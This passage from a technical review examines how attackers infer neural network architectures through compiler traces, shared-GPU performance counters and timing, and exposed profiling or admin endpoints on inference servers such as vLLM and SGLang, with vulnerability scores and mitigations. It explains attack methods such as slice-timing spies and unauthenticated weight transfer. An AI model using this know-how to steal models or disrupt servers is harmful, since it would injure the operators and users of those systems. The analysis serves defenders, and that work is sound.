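|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.6 |
| TVM, VGG-16 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GLOW, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 71.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GLOW, VGG-16 | 81.3 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the L1 errors to GLOW optimising less thoroughly than TVM. One of GLOW's convolution loops touches enough data to fill the L1 cache twice, so the attacker finds every part of the cache displaced and learns little. The L1 results support their claim that better optimisation leaks more, but the last-level cache results don't, because there DeepCache recovered everything from GLOW's programs and slightly less from TVM's. The experiment is therefore better evidence that both compilers produce recognisable code than that heavier optimisation always makes recognition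 easier.

DeepCache doesn't recover the connections between operators directly, but the settings narrow them down. One operator can feed another only if their array sizes match. Liu and colleagues count N × 2^(N−1) ways to connect N operators, which is more than ten million for either test network. Size matching leaves 16 possibilities for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18.

### What compilation hides and exposes

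Compilation permanently hides layers that leave no separate computation, such as a batch normalisation merged into a convolution's weights. The network computes the same result with or without the merge, so the missing layers matter more to someone who wants to retrain the design than to someone who wants a working copy.

Fusion also hides which activation function follows a convolution, but only if the names in the profile don't reveal it. Fusion therefore hides more with PyTorch's compiler, which uses generic names by default, than in TVM's sample trace, which lists every fused operator by name.

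The convolutions and matrix multiplications are much harder to hide because they remain in order, and their running times and data volumes still depend on their dimensions. Fusion may make them easier to count, because an uncompiled convolution can launch more than ten kernels, while TVM's sample trace has one event per convolution.

The effect of tuning on the attack depends on whether the attacker can reproduce it. Liu and colleagues assume that the compiler always optimises a given architecture in the same way, so the attacker can prepare matching examples. But AutoTVM's search includes random choices, so two runs could produce different kernels for the same layer. A defender who kept the tuned version private might make the attacker's examples less useful, but none of these experiments compares separately tuned copies of the same network.

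*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews attacks on models that run on users' devices. It finds that fusion in TVM-compiled models defeats traditional reverse engineering, but that machine-learning methods can reconstruct compiled models almost perfectly. Attackers in that setting often have the compiled program itself, not just a profile.

This evidence suggests that compilation is an effective defense against an attacker who relies on an existing tool, but a much weaker one against an attacker who can compile and profile networks with the same compiler.

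### Transformers and fused attention

None of these experiments reconstructs a transformer. The only transformer tested was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Trawicki and colleagues found that DeepSniffer failed to profile it usefully, which they attribute to operators DeepSniffer had not been trained on. DeepSniffer's seven layer types don't include attention or the normalisation that transformers use. DeepCache's tests cover only convolutions, fully connected layers and pooling, and Sun and colleagues report results for convolutional and recurrent networks.

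The structure of a transformer suggests that fused attention would hide the number of attention heads from an observer who measures write volume. Suppose the example block from the introduction, with 128 tokens and a width of 512, has eight heads. Without fusion, the kernel that computes the scores writes one 128×128 array per head, or 131,072 numbers. An observer who knows the number of tokens can divide this by 128² and get eight. A fused attention kernel keeps the scores on the chip and writes only its final output, which is 128×512 numbers regardless of the number of heads. The kernel's name might still reveal the number of heads.

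The sequence of matrix multiplications around the attention step repeats in every block, so an observer could probably still count the blocks and estimate the model's width and the size of its feed-forward layers.

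## Watching another user's model through shared GPU counters

An attacker who only shares a GPU with the victim has much less access than the attackers described so far. They can't start the victim's program, read its file or attach a profiler to it, and their performance counters normally cover only their own program's kernels. But two programs on one GPU slow each other down and push each other's data out of the caches, so the attacker's measurements of their own program contain some information about the victim's.

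### How two programs share a GPU

By default, an NVIDIA GPU gives one program the entire chip for a short time slice, then switches to the next. Kim, Lim and colleagues (*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, USENIX Security 2026) found that a slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds on three GPUs released between 2018 and 2022. A program that finishes its work sooner gets a shorter slice.

Taking turns wastes capacity when each program needs only part of the chip. NVIDIA therefore offers the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several CUDA programs run kernels at the same time. Some of its server GPUs also support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which physically divides the chip into separate parts.

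Cloud providers can also give each virtual machine its own virtual GPU. Liu, Wei and colleagues explain in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (2019) that virtual machines take turns on Intel's and NVIDIA's physical GPUs, while AMD assigns each virtual machine its own cores.

### Why a spy's own counters change

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) were the first to use this sharing to spy on another program through GPU performance counters, in *Rendered Insecure*. Their spy program runs without administrator rights. It keeps the GPU's caches, memory and arithmetic units busy and reads the counters for its own kernels.

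A simplified example shows how a neighbour's memory use affects these counters. The shared cache of the Tesla K40, one of the GPUs in the study, holds 1.5 MB. If the spy runs alone and reads the same 1 MB repeatedly, it finds the data in the cache every time after the first. If a neighbour reads 1 MB of other data between two passes, the cache can't hold both, so it evicts some of the spy's data and the spy's count of cache misses rises. If the neighbour reads only 0.25 MB, all of the spy's data stays in the cache. The spy learns roughly how much memory the neighbour uses and when, but not the values it reads.

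On a CPU, an attacker can also check which part of the cache the victim used, as DeepCache does. Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered this impractical on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches, and instead used totals for each kernel. Researchers have since adapted these cache attacks to GPUs, but the examples that Kim and colleagues list recover websites, keystrokes and encryption keys, not neural networks.

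### Recovering the size of one layer

For their neural-network experiment, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used a victim program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU test programs. It trains a small network by back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting weights. They varied its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. A larger input layer has more weights, so it causes more memory traffic and disturbs the spy for longer.

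The spy and the victim ran at the same time, with part of the spy on every processor group of the GPU. The spy launched its own kernels one after another and read its counters at the end of each, for 100 kernels per recording. The most informative counters were:

- writes to the GPU's main memory
- read requests to the memory chips
- the amount of data passing through the first-level cache
- misses in the shared second-level cache
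- the reasons why instructions had to wait.

The researchers summarised each counter's readings over time with statistics such as their average, spread and skew (how lopsided the values are). They then trained three classifiers to predict the size of the input layer. The best one compared each recording with its three nearest neighbours in the training data. Its precision, the share of its predictions for a given size that were correct, averaged 88.6% across the sizes. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 86.6%.

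According to the paper's introduction, a spy can reconstruct the internal structure of a network with high accuracy, but in this experiment the attacker recovers only the size of the input layer. The attacker also knows beforehand which program the victim is running. If the sizes were successive powers of two, the classifier only had to choose among 11 of them, each double the one before. The input layer is also the least secret part of many networks, since its size follows from the data the network accepts.

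The experiment shows that counters for one program's kernels can carry information about another program's network. But it recovers far less than InferNet could from a profile of the victim itself, which was enough to identify which of 60 complete architectures the victim used.

### Two scores for one vulnerability

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which published a notice in November 2018 and gave the vulnerability the identifier CVE-2018-6260. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US vulnerability database, describes it as a side channel in the performance counters that may expose application data. An attacker needs an account on the machine and can't exploit it over a network.

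NVIDIA scored the vulnerability at 2.2 (low) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a higher score of 5.5 (medium), and Rapid7's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) gives the ratings behind the same score. CVSS adds a number for an attack's impact to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up. The last three rows of the table follow from its published formula.

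| Rating | NVIDIA | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Another user has to do something | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Impact | 1.41 | 3.60 |
| Ease of attack | 0.76 | 1.83 |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

Most of the gap comes from the confidentiality rating. Changing it alone would raise NVIDIA's score from 2.2 to 4.4. For neural networks, the 2018 experiment supports NVIDIA's lower rating, because the spy learned only the size of one layer. The higher rating makes more sense for the paper's other attacks, which identified the websites a person visited. NVIDIA also assumes that another user has to do something for the attack to work. That fits web browsing better than an inference server, which may run its model all day.

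### Restricting counters to administrators

NVIDIA's fix lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. It arrived with driver 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows. NVIDIA also patched several older driver series, so some drivers with lower version numbers also have the fix.

Installing a patched driver doesn't necessarily turn on the restriction. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) tells administrators to take further action after the update, which Naked Security described as several manual steps in NVIDIA's control panel. NVIDIA's current help page, *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, says that installing a recent driver may have removed ordinary users' access, and explains how to restore it. Defenders therefore have to check the setting itself. On NVIDIA's embedded platforms, such as those in cars, profiling requires enabling profiler support in the device's system software and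 then running the profiler as root, Linux's unrestricted administrator.

Until recently, the Linux setting applied to all ordinary users or none. NVIDIA's R610 driver series introduced three separate permissions. Two of them distinguish between a context, the address space that a program's kernels usually share, and the device, which is the whole GPU. The last column of the table is inferred from NVIDIA's descriptions, not from tests.

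| Permission | What the user can record | What it may reveal about a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| `profiler-context` | Profiling data within a context | Its effects on the user's own kernels |
| `profiler-device` | The same, plus profiling data for the whole GPU | Its activity directly, as part of the GPU's totals |
| `trace-device` | A hardware trace of the whole GPU | When it was active |

The narrowest permission may not stop the 2018 attack, because that spy already read only the counters for its own kernels. Whether the attack still works would depend on which counters remain available within a context and whether a neighbour's activity still affects them. None of the studies covered here tested this. According to Kim and colleagues, programs that share a GPU through MPS also share the MPS server's context, so the context boundary may separate them less.

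An administrator can grant each permission to one user, a group or everyone, but the permission applies to every GPU the user can access. Suppose a developer uses one GPU for testing and shares another with a production model. If the administrator lets the developer profile the test GPU, the developer can profile the shared one too. To prevent this, the administrator would have to take away the developer's access to the shared GPU.

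The older setting still works alongside the new permissions, but NVIDIA plans to remove it in a later release. If it allows everyone to profile, every user has full access regardless of the new permissions. If it restricts profiling to administrators, the new permissions can make exceptions. The driver's status report for the older setting doesn't show these exceptions, so an administrator who checks only that report could wrongly conclude that no ordinary user can read the counters.

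### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the software it needs but runs on the host's operating system and GPU driver. Its users can read the counters only if the host allows it or an administrator starts the container with an extra privilege. Before driver R565, the privilege required was the very broad Linux `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Since R565, the narrower `CAP_PERFMON`, intended for performance monitoring, has been enough. Either privilege allows unrestricted profiling, so a container that has one could measure the whole GPU, including other containers' work.

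A virtual machine has its own operating system and GPU driver. With virtual GPUs, the provider's software sits between that driver and the hardware, and Liu and colleagues report that this software typically blocks the virtual machine from reading the performance counters. NVIDIA's 2019 update also covered its virtual GPU software, with separate instructions for each hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

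Some cloud customers get one or more whole GPUs inside a virtual machine. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, point out that the major cloud providers let customers install any version of the driver. A customer can therefore install one from before 2019, which has no restriction on profiling. They may not need to, because the current driver always lets the root user profile, and customers often have root access in their own virtual machines.

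The restriction works best on a server whose owner controls the driver and gives other users ordinary accounts. It offers little protection when the potential spy administers the operating system the driver runs on.

### Reading counters after the restriction

Leaky DNN, an attack published by Wei and colleagues in 2020, exploited this weakness. According to Kim and colleagues, the attackers installed an unpatched driver in their own virtual machine and read the performance counters while a victim in another virtual machine trained a network on the same GPU. They inferred architectural settings of a simple fully connected network, ZFNet and VGG16. The attack needs a profiling interface and recovers more about the architecture than the 2018 experiment did.

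NVBleed instead uses the counters for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Large models often run on several GPUs, which exchange data over this link. Some NVLink counters report only the user's own traffic, but others report the total for all programs on the link. A spy that reads the totals can count the victim's traffic directly instead of inferring it from cache misses. The spy also doesn't have to run on the victim's GPU, only on one connected to it.

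The amount of traffic can help identify a network during training. In the NVBleed tests, each GPU processed part of the training data, so the GPUs had to combine their weight updates after every step. AlexNet has about 61 million weights in its standard form, and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. At four bytes per weight, one set of updates takes about 244 MB for AlexNet and 102 MB for ResNet-50. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why the two networks are easy to tell apart. During inference, a model that fits on one GPU may cause no NVLink traffic.

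Zhang and colleagues tested whether a spy could identify which of 18 applications a victim was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were machine-learning models in training. They recorded each application 50 times on two machines, a DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud server with V100 GPUs. In one test, the spy only timed its own transfers, which took longer when the victim was using the link. In the other, it also read the counters. The table gives the F1 score of the best classifier in each case.

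| Machine | GPUs the victim used | Timing only (%) | Timing and counters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| DGX-1 | 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| DGX-1 | 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| Google Cloud | 2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| Google Cloud | 4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| Google Cloud | 8 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 97.8% includes the counters, but they added only about two correct answers over timing alone, out of 180 test recordings. On the DGX-1, the counters helped much more, adding about 7 to 10 percentage points. So NVBleed benefits from a profiling interface but can still work fairly well by timing contention alone.

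All these results concern whole applications on a known list. Zhang and colleagues left recovering layer settings to future work. They also tested only the first two generations of NVLink, not the versions in the A100 and later GPUs.

NVBleed also includes an attack between virtual machines, which does depend on counters. The spy and the victim had separate GPUs, joined by a link that neither was using. The spy couldn't slow the victim's transfers, so it had no timing signal, but its counters still rose and fell with the victim's traffic. The spy used them to identify which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

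This is weaker evidence of a leak between cloud customers than it may seem. The researchers rented one Google Cloud machine with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it, so they didn't test the boundary Google maintains between its customers. They also didn't try to identify a neural network across virtual machines.

### Spying with only a clock

Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that a spy did not need performance counters. In their setup, two virtual machines shared an Intel GPU. The spy's virtual machine had no access to the counters, so it repeatedly ran a small kernel that read a number, squared it and wrote it back. The kernel took longer when the victim was using the memory or arithmetic units heavily.

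The victim ran one of five image networks: AlexNet, VGG-16 or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. Given 1,000 timings per recording, two of the classifiers identified the network correctly every time. Unlike the experiments above, this one targeted inference, which is what a deployed model does. But there were only five candidates, the GPU was a small one built into a desktop processor, and no other virtual machines added noise.

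TimeSlice-Sandwich, the attack by Kim and colleagues, doesn't need the two programs to compete for memory or arithmetic units. It measures how long the victim's turns on the GPU last. The spy runs a kernel that does nothing for 2.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than the maximum slice. The GPU has to split this kernel over two slices, and the victim gets its turn in between. If v is the length of the victim's slice in milliseconds, the total time is approximately:

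t ≈ 2.5 + v + 0.2

The last term is the overhead the researchers measured. For example, if the total is 3.2 milliseconds, the victim ran for about 0.5 milliseconds. The spy repeats the measurement thousands of times, and a classifier learns the pattern of slice lengths for each candidate network.

A slice can contain many kernels, so this method is much too coarse to time individual layers like those in the worked examples. The maximum slice length also makes some networks harder to tell apart. The ResNets used almost their full slice nearly every time, with most measurements between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds. The spy has to distinguish them by small timing differences and by the pattern over one training epoch, a single pass through the victim's 4,000 training images.

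Kim and colleagues tried to identify which of 20 image networks a victim was training, on three GPUs of different generations. The average F1 score was 94.4%, and it changed little when the victim trained on different images from those used for the attacker's reference recordings. The result is more impressive because the candidates included similar designs, such as five depths of ResNet. But this is again closed-set identification, and the researchers tested only training, not inference.

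Other programs running on the GPU make the attack less reliable. On an RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues ran one to three copies of an unrelated program in the background, both when preparing the attack and when carrying it out. The overall average F1 score fell to 73.7%. The average was 85.9% when the number of copies was the same in both phases and 67.7% when it differed. The lowest score, 50.2%, came with one copy during preparation and three during the attack. Random guessing among 20 networks would be right 5% of the time.

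An attacker could raise the chance of success by preparing recordings at several noise levels and choosing the set that matches the current load. Kim and colleagues note that ordinary users can estimate the load with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's status tool, which reports the GPU's utilisation and the number of active processes. The attack requires no profiling interface, only timing functions that are available to any CUDA program and that NVIDIA's restriction doesn't cover.

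Switching to MPS would stop this attack between two CUDA programs, because they would no longer take turns. Kim and colleagues saw no sign of time slices when they tested this. But the programs would then run at the same time, which the 2018 spy relied on. A spy without access to counters could still time its own kernels, as Liu and colleagues did, although they tested virtual GPUs, not MPS.

These attacks also require the spy to run its own code on the victim's machine. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers can get a virtual machine onto a victim's server, but they assumed this step in their own tests. An attack seems more plausible on a university cluster or company server where many people share GPUs than on a cloud service that gives each customer separate ones. A malicious web page is not currently a practical substitute for a local program. Kim and colleagues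 concluded that browsers lack the control and timing their attack needs.

### AMD and Intel

None of this research establishes whether AMD and Intel GPU drivers restrict performance counters by default. Naked Security reported in 2019 that the vulnerability affects all GPU makers, but Naghibijouybari and colleagues demonstrated their counter attacks only on NVIDIA GPUs. They noted that AMD offered counters on Linux and Windows, and sent a draft of their paper to AMD and Intel so the companies could check their products. Liu and colleagues lacked counters in their Intel experiment because of virtualisation, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user could read on the host.

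Restricting counter access by default would still let an attacker measure timing. Kim and colleagues haven't tested their attack on AMD or Intel GPUs, but they expect it to work because both use time slices and provide similar timing functions. Intel's default slice is 5 milliseconds, so an attacker would need a longer kernel than on NVIDIA's hardware.

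## Profiling and debugging endpoints on inference servers

A remote client can only send requests to the server's endpoints, the network addresses of the server's separate functions. It can't run a spy program on the server's machine because it has no account there. Most clients need only the endpoints that return the model's answers, but many inference servers also have endpoints for recording a profile, inspecting the configuration or stopping the engine. If an operator leaves one of these unprotected, anyone who can connect to it can use it.

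### Starting a trace over the network

TensorFlow Serving gives a remote client the most direct access to a profile because it returns the trace to whoever requests it. TensorFlow's guide to profiling inference requests uses TensorBoard, which displays traces in a web browser. The user enters the address of the server's gRPC port (gRPC is a protocol for calling functions on another machine) and starts a capture. TensorBoard requests a trace from the server while an inference request is running and saves it in the user's folder.

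The guide's example is a toy model that halves a number and adds 2. The trace shows the server reading two variables, then running a multiplication and an addition, which is the model's complete architecture. The trace doesn't show the constants, but a user can calculate them from the model's outputs. Inputs of 1 and 2 return 2.5 and 3, so the model multiplies by 0.5 and adds 2. A real network has far too many weights to recover this way, but its trace would still list the operators in order.

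The launch command in this guide includes no profiling option, yet the server accepts TensorBoard's profiling request. The server receives these requests on its gRPC port, which clients can also use for ordinary prediction requests, so a firewall that leaves the port open for clients may expose the profiler too. If clients use only the server's other port, which accepts ordinary web requests, the operator can close the gRPC port to outsiders.

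vLLM has one endpoint that starts a recording and another that stops it. According to vLLM's profiling guide, the operator has to configure profiling when launching the server. The server then writes the traces to a folder on its own disk, so a remote caller can cause a recording without being able to read it. The caller would need another way in, such as a storage volume that several machines share. vLLM also prints a table of total GPU time by default, which could reach anyone with access to the server's logs.

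vLLM leaves out tensor shapes by default, but the request that starts a profiling session can turn them on. The default therefore does not prevent a caller who can reach this endpoint from adding layer sizes to the trace. vLLM also records call stacks by default, and these may name the source file of the model's family.

SGLang, another server for language models, has similar endpoints and also writes its traces to disk. Its sample request includes the output folder. SGLang-Omni, its sister project for audio models, also lets the caller set the location, using a template for the trace's path, according to the project's *API Server Design* documentation. vLLM accepts only a short file-name prefix made of letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, so the caller can't choose another folder. A server that accepts a complete path has to check it, or a caller could write files wherever the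 server's process has permission.

Profiling routes can also appear on a port that operators think of as harmless. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests over many inference servers, has a system server that provides performance metrics and also has routes that start and stop PyTorch's profiler on SGLang workers. A firewall rule that lets a monitoring service collect the metrics might therefore also let it start the profiler, unless the rule restricts which URL paths the service can request.

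### Reading a transformer's depth from a summary

A caller who obtained only a summary table could still learn a good deal about a language model. vLLM's profiling guide includes part of a summary from NVIDIA's Nsight Systems. The table below lists four kernels from that summary, with shortened names.

| Kernel | Purpose | Calls | Calls divided by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fused_add_rms_norm` | Addition and normalisation | 37,824 | 1,182 |
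| `act_and_mul`, `silu` | Activation in the feed-forward part | 18,912 | 591 |
| `rotary_embedding` | Position of each token | 18,912 | 591 |
| `reshape_and_cache_flash` | Storing keys and values | 18,880 | 590 |

The kernel names show the activation function (SiLU), the normalisation type and the position encoding method. The call counts indicate the depth. If a kernel runs once in every block, its call count is the number of blocks times the number of passes through the network. The largest number that divides both call counts, 18,912 and 18,880, is 32, which is also the number of blocks in Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the guide's example commands.

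The largest depth consistent with these counts is 32, which also fits the normalisation kernel, with two calls per block in each pass. The calculation doesn't prove that the depth is 32, because a network with 16 blocks would give the same counts after 1,182 and 1,180 passes.

Because a transformer repeats one block many times, this calculation works even for a model that isn't on a list of known models, unlike closed-set identification. It doesn't give the model's width, which the observer would have to estimate from the durations.

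The vLLM project also publishes traces of selected open models, which it records every week to look for changes in performance. An attacker trying to identify a model from its profile could use these traces as references instead of renting a GPU to record their own, but only if the published ones came from hardware and software similar enough to the victim's.

### Endpoints that describe the model

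Some servers return the architecture directly. One of SGLang's endpoints returns the model's path, its type (such as `qwen2`) and the name of its architecture (such as `Qwen2ForCausalLM`). The path can be a Hugging Face repository name, which often identifies the model's exact size and version. If a company has fine-tuned a public model and stored it under a private name, the endpoint still reveals the model's family. A caller with access to this endpoint has little reason to analyse timings unless the company has changed the published design.

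Another SGLang endpoint returns the operator's launch settings, the token limits, and the sizes of the memory pools. These values can also reveal something about the architecture. Suppose the server reported an 8.192 GB pool for stored keys and values, with room for 100,000 tokens. Each token would take 81,920 bytes, or 40,960 two-byte numbers. Half of these are keys, so the number of blocks times the width of one block's keys is 20,480. This fits the design inferred earlier for granite-3.1-2b, with 40 blocks and keys of 512 numbers, but it also fits 20 blocks with keys of 1,024.

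SGLang can also record how often a mixture-of-experts model selects each of its experts. In such a model, the feed-forward part of a block contains several alternative networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A list with one count per expert shows how many experts there are. If 1,000 tokens have passed through a block and its counts add up to 8,000, each token passed through eight experts. SGLang now allows a caller to start, stop or save this recording only if the operator has set an administrator key and the caller sends it.

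vLLM reveals less by default. Its endpoint for detailed server configuration exists only in a development mode. A separate launch option adds an endpoint that returns the settings of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. vLLM's *Security* warns that such templates can reveal how the operator has designed its prompts.

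However, vLLM will tokenize text for callers who have no API key. Model families often have their own tokenizers, so a client could compare the server's tokens with those of public models to narrow down the family. None of the identification studies described earlier tested this. vLLM also reports its software version and current load without a key. The version would help an attacker prepare matching reference profiles, and the load would show when the server is quiet enough for cleaner timings.

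llama.cpp, another popular server for language models, has a debugging view of its slots, each of which holds a request in progress. In some versions, the view includes the text of the prompt. For an operator with an ordinary open model, that would be a worse leak than the architecture, because the prompts belong to the operator's users.

### From slowing a server to controlling its engine

A caller who can start a profile has some control over the server, because profiling significantly slows inference. vLLM tells end users never to turn it on for this reason. Stopping a profile can also take a long time. vLLM took about ten minutes to write the traces for about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A caller can leave the number of recorded steps unlimited, and the server rejects any new profiling session until someone stops the current one.

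Other endpoints let callers interfere with the service directly. The table lists the main ones in vLLM, roughly from least to most severe. None of them requires the server's API key, a secret that clients send with their requests.

| Function | Effect | When vLLM provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a profile | Slower answers | Profiling configured at launch |
| Reset a cache | Disrupted service | Development mode |
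| Pause generation | No answers until someone resumes it | Server generates text |
| Abort requests | Work in progress is lost | Server generates text |
| Put the engine to sleep | No answers until someone wakes it | Development mode |
| Update the weights | The model may behave differently | Server generates text |
| Call any engine method | Control over the engine | Development mode |

The pausing and aborting endpoints are the easiest to overlook, because an operator has to opt in to profiling and development mode but gets the pause function by serving any model that generates text. A stranger could use it to make the service unavailable.

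The weight-update function has a legitimate use in reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the server that generates the model's answers. It needs more protection than the pause function because a caller could use it to alter the answers without causing a visible failure.

vLLM reserves its strongest warning for the endpoint that calls arbitrary methods on the engine, which it describes as "extremely dangerous". Development mode enables this endpoint, and vLLM says operators should never use that mode in production. It gives the same advice about profiler endpoints.

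### What the API key protects

Setting an API key in vLLM protects only some of the server's paths, although an operator might reasonably expect it to protect them all. An earlier version of vLLM's security page listed only paths that begin with `/v1`, which include the standard chat and text completion functions. The current version adds the prefixes `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`.

The extra prefixes protect more inference functions, including one that the older page listed as open to anyone. But the list of unprotected control functions has also grown, from three on the older page to nine on the current one. The additions include functions that abort requests and update weights. The older page may have been incomplete, so vLLM may not have added all six functions since then, but an operator still can't rely on an old list of endpoints to block.

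vLLM's API key doesn't prevent strangers from using the model, because an endpoint compatible with Amazon's SageMaker service runs the same inference functions without a key. An attacker can time responses from this endpoint to help estimate the model's architecture.

Until June 2026, attackers could also bypass the key on the paths it does cover. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an authentication bypass caused by the way vLLM's web framework trusted the web server beneath it. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. It could have exposed any function protected only by the key, though it was not in a profiler or debugging tool itself.

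SGLang has separate keys for users and administrators, and the user key doesn't unlock the administrative functions. If the operator hasn't set an administrator key, the server refuses requests to load new weights from disk. This default is safer because an operator who forgets to set the key disables the function instead of exposing it. The endpoint that clears the cache is an exception, since it requires the administrator key only if the operator has set one.

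### Six flaws in SGLang

In July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published note VU#281278 about six vulnerabilities in SGLang. It reported that most required no authentication and that its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. The severity scores in the last column of the table come from *CVE-2026-15974*, a page by the patching-software company Action1, and use the same ten-point CVSS scale as the scores for NVIDIA's performance-counter vulnerability.

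| Vulnerability | Part of the server | Weakness | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Loading adapters (small additions to a model's weights) | Unsafe loading of data | Attacker runs code | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-15971 | Debugging dumper | Sandbox escape | Attacker runs code | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Image addresses in chat requests | Requests to addresses an attacker chooses | Access to local files and internal services | 6.5 |
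| CVE-2026-15976 | Loading new weights | Unsafe loading of data | Attacker runs code | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-15977 | Server information | Poorly protected credentials | Keys leak | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Weight transfer | Missing authentication | Attacker copies all weights | 7.5 |

None of the six flaws is in the endpoints that start and stop SGLang's profiler. The most closely related one is in the dumper, an optional debugging component with its own network port. This flaw affects only servers whose operator has set that port. It lets an attacker escape the dumper's sandbox (the restrictions on what its code may do) and run code when the server handles inference requests.

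The dumper's CVSS score of 9.8 measures how severe the flaw is on a server where the dumper is on. It doesn't reflect how many servers are at risk, because CVSS doesn't lower a score when a feature is off by default. An operator should therefore first check whether the dumper is on.

If the operator had set only the administrator key, the server-information endpoint, a debugging aid, returned API keys and information about the file that holds the server's encryption key. If the returned API keys included the administrator key, a caller could have used the functions it was meant to protect. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15977* (2026), the official record, classes the flaw as insufficiently protected credentials. *CVE-2026-15977* by Wiz, a cloud security company, recommends replacing any keys and certificates that the endpoint may have exposed.

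The weight-transfer flaw is the most serious for anyone who wants to keep a model secret. On a server with no API keys, an attacker could make SGLang broadcast the model's weights through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, and collect all of them. The dimensions of the weight arrays would also reveal most of the layer sizes. Estimating those sizes from a trace would be slow and unreliable by comparison.

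Both leaks nevertheless have a CVSS score of 7.5. CVSS has only one top rating for loss of confidentiality, so a leaked password and a stolen model that cost millions to train can get the same rating. An operator of a proprietary model should rank the weight-transfer flaw higher than its score suggests, while an operator of a public model may care more about the leaked keys.

It isn't clear which release fixed each flaw. CERT/CC wrote on 30 July that no patches were available. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* and its record of the credentials leak both list versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. But a package index dates SGLang (2026) version 0.5.16 to 25 July, five days before CERT/CC's note. The affected range may end at 0.5.15 because 0.5.16 contained a fix, or only because nobody had checked a later version. Action1 says that an update resolves the vulnerabilities but doesn't name a fixed version.

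According to later documentation, SGLang requires an administrator key to use the function that loads new weights from disk, through which attackers could exploit CVE-2026-15976. The loading code itself may still be unsafe. The maintainers had also begun replacing the data format responsible for some of the flaws, but CERT/CC found that the old format was still enabled by default in July. CERT/CC advised operators to disable the old format and any endpoints they don't use, and to keep the server away from untrusted networks.

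### Ray's profiling page and TVM's measurement server

Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, had a flaw in the profiler itself. CVE-2023-6019 was a command-injection flaw in the dashboard page that records how a program uses the CPU. The server passed part of a request to the operating system in a way that could turn it into a command. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on its machine without logging in, and so could look for the model file instead of interpreting a profile. Ray fixed the flaw in version 2.8.1.

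In many installations, the flaw in Ray's profiling page gave attackers little or no new access. Under Ray's security model, as vLLM summarises it, anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can already run any code on any of its machines. The flaw mattered more where an operator had blocked the normal way of submitting programs but left the dashboard open so that colleagues could watch their jobs.

TVM's remote-procedure server runs its callers' code by design. Developers use it to send compiled functions to another device and measure how long they take, and AutoTVM can use it to tune kernels for a phone or a small board. TVM's documentation warns that the server assumes trusted users and a trusted network, because anyone who can access it can write files and execute code. No patch removes this ability because the tool needs it to work.

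There appears to be no documented case of an intruder using a server's profiling endpoint to learn a secret architecture. Attackers have broken into Ray clusters, most prominently in the ShadowRay campaign that the security company Oligo reported in 2024, but they used the job-submission interface. CERT/CC doesn't mention any attacks on SGLang. Action1 reports working demonstrations for every flaw in the table except the one in adapter loading. These show that attacks are feasible, but they aren't evidence that anyone has carried one out.

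The lack of known cases of architecture theft through profiling endpoints is weak evidence that none has happened. A profile request looks like ordinary administration, and no data goes missing to alert the victim. Still, an intruder who finds an unprotected server can usually profit more from using the model for free, stealing credentials or taking control of the machine than from learning the model's architecture.

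### Whether a trusted network is a reasonable assumption

Developers usually reply that they never intended these tools for the open internet. PyTorch's distributed computing functions omit an authorisation protocol for speed, and they accept connections from anywhere. vLLM's developers call this behaviour known and intentional. They also treat an entire Ray cluster as a single zone of trust, in which any program may see any other's credentials.

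The argument works well for a research cluster. If every user can already run any program on every machine, a password on the profiler protects almost nothing and adds work for the people who need the tool. An operator who connects such a cluster to the internet against the documentation's advice is then at fault.

The assumption of a trusted network works less well for an inference server, which has to respond to requests from people who should not be able to run programs on it. vLLM puts user and administrator functions on the same web server. The operator can't hide that server because users need to reach it, so the assumption fails in normal use.

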